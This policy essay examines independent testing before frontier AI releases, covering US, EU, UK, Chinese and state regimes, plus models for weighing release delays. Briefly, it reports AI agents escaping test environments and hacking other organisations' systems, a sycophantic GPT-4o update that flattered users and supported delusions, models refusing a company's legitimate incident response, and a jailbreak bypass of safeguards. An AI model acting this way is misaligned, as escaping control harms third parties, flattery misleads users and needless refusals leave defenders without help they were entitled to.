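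A result can also become outdated even when the product hasn't changed. Someone may invent a new kind of jailbreak or leak the test questions, or evaluators may find a better way to bring out a model's abilities. Signed reports can also become unreliable if researchers discover a flaw in the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues include the version of the hardware's software in each report so that people can stop accepting reports from versions with known flaws.

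Urgent repairs need an exception, because waiting for an evaluator would leave a known fault open to attackers. A developer that discovers a working jailbreak should fix its filter immediately and have it retested afterwards. It should stop advertising the old score until the retest is complete.

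## What governments can inspect and what the law requires

Developers could adopt signed test reports and expiry dates voluntarily, or governments could require them, though none has so far. As of early December 2026, none of the main regimes in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China makes the release of a frontier model depend on tests that the public can verify. Officials often see far more than the public, including models with their safeguards removed. But most can't stop a launch, and US officials have become more secretive about what they find.

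| Regime | What officials can see | When | Can they stop a release? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements (US) | Models, often without safeguards | Before and after release | No | Very little since June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Models that are very good at hacking, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them | Not under the order | Neither the standards nor the results |
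| Export controls (US) | No set inspection | Used three days after a release | In effect, yes | Mostly the company's account |
| White House accord (US) | Nothing specified | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No | No reports promised |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days | No | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release |
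| New York RAISE Act | Registrations and incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | No | Safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor checks the company | Yearly from 2028 | No | Safety framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers' risk reports; on request, the model and source code | Reports around release; inspections afterwards | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | Summaries, where necessary |
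| UK AISI | Whatever developers agree to show | Usually before release | No | Some findings, often after release |
| China's chatbot rules | The service and its test results | Before public launch | Yes | That the service is registered |

### What CAISI sees

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

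This is better access than most private evaluators get, but it depends on the developers' consent, and the work concentrates on national security. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator. She would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, that also tested for problems such as threats to privacy. Nobody in the US government currently tests frontier models for such problems before release.

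The public never had a right to CAISI's results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CAISI still published some assessments until June, when White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements.

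AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. Both could happen, and if CAISI publishes no findings, outsiders won't be able to tell whether officials have softened any.

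### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. Security agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
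2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

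The 30-day period in the third step ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The public may get the model well after the partners do, so officials could have more than 30 days before public release. They could also have much less, because 30 days is a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. A full 30 days contains about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 says independent evaluations often need.

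The order covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The process does not address bias, emotional dependence or the treatment of minors. The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Government systems that hold sensitive details about several companies' models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

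Officials can't use the order to block a launch, because its provisions can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, his administration used a different law to take a model off the market.

### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

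The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

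A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the testers either missed the bypass or did not look for it. The public can't tell which, because neither Anthropic nor the government published what the tests covered.

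Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power applied, since export rules don't control remote access and customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy.

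The best evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were adequate came from CAISI, which tested the old and new versions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI was under orders not to publish, so the public learned of this favourable finding from Anthropic, whose product was under investigation. A short statement from CAISI would have been much more convincing.

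Lutnick lifted the controls in return for several commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* lists them as detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers help the government's testers.

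Anthropic said in a public statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard. The company has an interest in criticising the order, but it is right about the procedure, because without a transparent process outsiders may be unable to judge whether the government should have stopped a release.

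### The unpublished August framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process in detail. They finished on time, as Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports, but the White House decided not to publish the resulting framework. Only companies that take part may see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework is expected to contain the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that govern officials' access to models.

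CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the findings of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed because Sam Altman talked about it. If a company says nothing about a review of its next model, outsiders won't know whether the company declined to take part, passed easily or ignored a warning.

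Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the administration declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House declined to discuss the framework with Axios and did not answer CBS News, so the public has no full official defence of the secrecy. Some of it is easy to defend. A hacking benchmark may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, or include leaked questions in its training data. Companies may also show officials more if they know competitors won't see the details.

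These are good reasons to classify the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, but not to keep secret how long a review lasts, what kind of access officials ask for, or what happens when a model does badly, since a foreign hacker would learn almost nothing useful from those details.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights, makes a similar distinction. It joined 27 other groups in signing Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but insist that it disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They worry that if only large developers have read the framework, those developers could use it to entrench themselves at the expense of smaller companies and those that release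 their models' weights. They also argue that Congress needs to see the framework while drafting its own rules. Groups on both sides of the debate over regulation signed the letter, including Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favours regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes it.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, criticises the order for letting the NSA both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also notes that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although those partners get the most capable models before anyone else.

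Its proposal would keep the benchmarks classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments, and the agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would make errors less likely. However, the centres work for the Department of Defense and other agencies, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The public would benefit directly only if the centre that checked a model's assessment also published an unclassified conclusion under its own name.

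The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that also signed the letter, goes further and calls the whole arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing. That overstates the order, since a developer can legally ignore the process. But any developer that saw Fable 5 become unavailable for 18 days has good reason not to treat an official request as purely voluntary.

### The September accord

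On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of checks that they agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use
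- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House used weaker wording about boards, saying in a statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the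 same date to review compliance.

The accord sets a December deadline for hiring an auditor but no date for completing an audit, which is much harder. A company that already pays an outside evaluator might meet the deadline without changing anything. The commitments also don't specify how much the auditor may see or what other business it may do with the company, and both matter a great deal to the auditor's independence.

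The auditor's findings go to the board, and neither the four layers nor the new deadlines include a promise to publish them. Reporting to the board may still improve safety, because a board that learned of a serious fault could delay a launch. But the public could not verify the tests unless the company also let the auditor report publicly.

Nothing in the accord is legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, suggested a firmer arrangement in which auditors would report to boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He also pointed to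 existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after someone has been harmed, as part of the way to hold developers accountable.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

States have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

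SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but the developer can lawfully answer that it used none. The developer also writes the summary itself. The law therefore requires much of what Anthropic and OpenAI already did in their system cards, but it does not give readers a new way to check the numbers.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers to the authorities, and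 who may be the most likely to know that a published summary is wrong.

California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office can't demand a copy of a model before release or forbid the launch.

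The law mostly does not cover the ethics tests. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A chatbot shown to make thousands of teenagers lonelier would not meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the developers the act covers. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,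 the closest any of these three laws came to setting a condition on release. New York dropped that ban when it made the act more like California's law.

Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Journalists could therefore still correctly report in September 2026 that no US law required outside evaluation.

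Even after 2028, a yearly audit won't replace an outside test of each model before launch. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months in 2026, so a yearly audit could easily come after several releases. The auditor could still establish whether the company had followed its own framework each time, which would help customers of the next model but come too late for those who had used the previous one.

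Congress might override some of these laws before then. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft bill released in June would create federal rules and temporarily displace certain state AI laws. The Congressional Research Service lists another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require some models to be evaluated before deployment.

### The European Union

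The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach that threshold, so officials often hear about a model before it is finished. Developers must also test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the act doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

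Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

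Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating a full evaluation for a minor update would be wasteful, and a rule that nobody could satisfy would stop releases. But in each case the developer is the first to judge whether the exception applies. An outside evaluation might have contradicted the developer's conclusion that a model is "similarly safe", and evaluators are so scarce that a developer might search in good faith and find none available.

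Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version first. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable. Signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

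Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

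On paper, these are the strongest inspection powers of any Western regime, but a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve it or even read its report. The act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the Commission could inspect a model thoroughly and tell the public only a little about it.

The first big test of these powers may be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents because the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could punish a developer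 for a badly tested product but not for a dangerous test. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it may not cover these incidents.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, set the length of a test or delay a launch. It gets early access because developers agree to provide it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in early testing. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. That may have been a sound decision, since Anthropic reported three weeks later that nobody had yet found a complete universal jailbreak, but UK AISI could not have prevented the release if it had disagreed.

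Unlike its American counterpart, UK AISI still publishes findings under its own name. It has reported that it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and its results on GPT-6 Astra conflicted with OpenAI's. But the GPT-6 Astra results came out only after the launch, and because the testing is voluntary, the institute risks losing access if it embarrasses developers too often.

UK AISI's place in the testing order is also uncertain. The United States has reportedly asked to test new models first. Executive Order 14409 would have much the same effect, because it gives the US government access before any other trusted partner. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments would qualify as partners, and the British government did not respond to Axios's questions. If UK AISI has to wait up to 30 days and the launch date stays the same, it will have less time to test. Readers outside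 government would then be relying on a US tester that currently doesn't publish its findings, in place of UK AISI, which does.

### China's tests for chatbots

China comes closest to making a launch depend on test results. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers chatbots. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the application and tests the service, and the national office makes the final decision. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company develops or uses only internally.

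A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, sets the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. The company can run these tests itself or hire an outside organisation, before officials do their own.

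Some of this would improve Western practice. Developers have to meet published thresholds, and the limit on unnecessary refusals means they can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks include discrimination and privacy violations, so China requires tests for several risks that American laws on frontier models don't cover.

But the first category on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes criticism of the political system. A chatbot that answered honestly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would do worse on these tests than one that refused to answer. The document mentions help with biological weapons only as a longer-term risk for developers to watch, and sets no test for it. Passing therefore shows that officials found a chatbot acceptable, but doesn't show that it is safe.

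The public also can't check the results. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, and each service must display its registration number, but users don't see the questions, the scores or the officials' reasons. In California, by contrast, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments but doesn't need permission to launch. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a named independent evaluator to publish its findings before a release, with the dangerous details removed.

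## What is gained and lost by waiting

If developers had to wait for an independent evaluator to publish its findings before each release, everyone would get new models later. In return, the evaluator would sometimes find a serious fault while the developer could still fix it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the worst faults could do and whether anyone could undo it.

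### The case for releasing sooner

The most obvious loss from waiting is that people go without a useful product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's scientists used the restricted version, Mythos 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Companies choose their best examples for a launch, so most users probably gained much less. Users also still had the previous model, so in a delay they would have lost only the improvement over it.

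Some benefits of a model don't depend on its release. The Indian business newspaper Mint reports that on 1 August, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company published the model's solutions to ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. Each solution came with a proof that a computer program could check, so mathematicians did not have to trust OpenAI that it was correct.

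Delay can also hurt the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. This is a good argument when attackers already have similar tools, but defenders also need the models' safeguards to allow their work. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Those models refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

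The best argument for early release is that public use reveals safety problems that testing misses. Users try things that no tester thinks of, and a popular product has so many users that even very rare faults show up. METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used it for weeks. If evaluators learn that much from public use, a long wait may leave them knowing less than a short one followed by careful monitoring.

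### The case for waiting

People who use a chatbot accept some risk in exchange for its benefits. A patient whose operation is cancelled after an AI-assisted cyberattack on the hospital did not agree to any risk and may never have used the model. Adding up benefits and harms across society hides this difference, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety for bystanders than for customers.

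Some harm from releasing a model is irreversible. A developer can withdraw the model, but it can't recover stolen medical records or bring back people who died in an attack. Most of the benefits would still be available if the release came a month later, though a month's delay to a medical discovery could also lead to deaths.

Waiting would also help customers tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose two companies say they tested their models thoroughly, but one spent three months testing and the other a week. If customers can't see the difference, the careful company loses sales and gets nothing in return, so it has a reason to test less next time. A published independent finding would let it prove it had been careful. Waiting would have this benefit even if the evaluator found no faults.

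### How long a wait is worth

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the chance that a new model has a serious fault, and q the chance that a check finds the fault and gets it fixed. Let H be the harm the fault would otherwise do, B the benefit that society loses in each week of delay, and T the number of weeks. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × q × H > B × T

Suppose p is 2%, q is 0.4 and B is $30 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If the fault would cause $5 billion of harm, the check saves an expected $40 million, which justifies a wait of about 1.3 weeks. If it would cause $500 billion of harm, the check saves an expected $4 billion, which justifies a wait of about 133 weeks.

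The second figure, two and a half years, is the longest delay worth accepting if no shorter one would work. It is not a recommendation to wait that long, because a shorter check might catch nearly as much. Suppose a four-week check has a 0.3 chance of getting the fault fixed, an eight-week check has a 0.4 chance, and each four weeks costs $120 million. The first four weeks are worthwhile if the harm would exceed $20 billion, but the second four only if it would exceed $60 billion. Evaluators could help by estimating how much more they would find with extra time, which the experiment with planted faults would measure.

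The answer depends heavily on p, the chance of a serious fault. If p were 0.2% instead of 2%, $5 billion of harm would justify a delay of less than a day, and if it were 20%, a delay of 13 weeks. Careful people could easily disagree by this much, because tests provide little evidence about rare faults.

H should include only the harm that would occur before the developer could fix the fault after release. The justified delay might therefore range from almost none for a rude chatbot to a long one for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The calculation also leaves out rivals, who may release something similar during the delay.

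A developer deciding for itself will weigh its own lost revenue against the part of the harm it expects to pay for. If that part is a tenth, and its lost revenue equals society's loss from waiting, it will accept a wait of only 13 weeks, where society would accept 133.

### What economists say about learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to stop using it. Society becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once:

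current gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how quickly it would arrive if it does happen, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As in the waiting model, harm counts for more when nobody can undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and usually speeding up later. In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower for the better technology because they assume it also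 does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits keep growing for so long that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

They also find that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast. One remedy is to ban it temporarily, only in the sectors where it could do the most harm. This resembles releasing a model but withholding its most dangerous abilities.

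The results support a short pause less than they may appear to. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, however little it uses the technology. At the rate in their example, four weeks without a disaster would lower the estimated risk from 20% to about 19.94%. A wait of a few weeks is therefore useful only if somebody uses the time for testing. Acemoglu and Lensman also caution that the best speed of adoption depends on quantities that are still extremely uncertain.

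Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model, society discovers harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that use is reversible and that there are two periods. With b as the benefit per period, d the damage, μ the chance that AI is harmful and δ the weight on the second period, full adoption at once is worthwhile if:

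b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The last term is the benefit of continuing in the second period if no harm has appeared. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn from use would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%, while one who could learn, and stop if harm appeared, would accept up to about 39%.

Gans's results are more mixed when use is irreversible. A planner who expects AI to be beneficial should start more slowly, in case it turns out to be harmful. But a planner who expects it to be harmful may still want to try it on a small scale to find out whether it is.

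The best time to release a model depends partly on where faults are likely to appear. Biologists can test in private whether it gives dangerous advice about viruses, and the worst harm from such advice would be irreversible, so it makes sense to wait for their tests. But emotional dependence develops over months of conversation with real people, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce. Gans makes the same point about AI that interacts with human behaviour, though his model assumes that news of any harm discovered will reach someone who will act on it.

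### What OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users found it supporting delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

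OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the mistake. The company had made several changes at once, including a new training reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. It thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions from users.

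The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Three days of use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed the update within a week. Supporters of early release can cite this as evidence, but it was close to the best case for learning from use, because the fault was common and easy to recognise, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. A fault that made a few vulnerable users slowly more isolated might have gone unnoticed for months.

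Feedback from use also helped cause the problem. People often like flattery, so their thumbs-up ratings favored it, and OpenAI then ignored its experts because trial users approved. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the company's biggest error. A larger trial that measured the same things would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer.

A short wait would have done little harm, because the update was minor and users already had a working version, which made B in the waiting model small. In a few days, OpenAI could have written a basic test for flattery and asked the uneasy testers what was bothering them. Outsiders might have thought of such a test, but the company had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

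OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely. It also added tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but the public can't see how often an expert's doubts have since stopped a launch.

### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

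The law could let developers release models without waiting but make them pay for any harm. American states are now trying something like this. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

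Liability has advantages over approval. It doesn't delay releases, and a court can examine harm that has already happened rather than try to predict it. Lawyers can also demand internal documents, so a lawsuit may reveal test results that no evaluator saw. And liability covers harms that nobody thought to test for. California's law on frontier models, for example, barely addresses lonely or suicidal teenagers, but a state can still sue over harm to them.

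Lawsuits come only after the harm, and it can be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide when the person had other troubles. For the largest harms, the threat of damages is too weak, because few AI companies could pay for a $500 billion catastrophe. If paying $50 billion would bankrupt a company, it would lose no more from a harm ten times as large, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent one.

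Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous, but others would have helped patients. Fear of lawsuits may delay companies' releases as much as an approval requirement would.

It makes sense to require approval where harm could be enormous and irreversible, as with biological weapons, and to rely more on liability where harm is smaller and easier to trace. Independent tests would also make liability work better. The states' case depends heavily on whether OpenAI described its product truthfully, and parents could have compared a published outside finding with the company's claims before their children used the product.

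### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Developers use staged release to get some of a model's benefits while limiting the harm. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before hackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners by May. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

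Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the help of an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

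Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Early access helps defenders much less if they spend it waiting for repairs, so it should come with people or money to fix what the model finds. Anthropic has since begun shifting its support towards repairs.

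The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic replies in effect that publishing a flaw before its repair would help attackers, and that the usual 90 days for repairs had not passed. That is a good reason to hide the flaws for now, but an outside firm could still publish its own count of how many were real and how many remained unrepaired.

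Restricting access to a model is also difficult. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group used a contractor's systems and guessed the model's web address to get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). A developer that justifies an early release by saying only trusted partners can use the model should let an outsider test that claim.

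On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. In those 18 days it concluded that its new filters were good enough. Testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting faults, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, but the public had no independent finding that explained the change.

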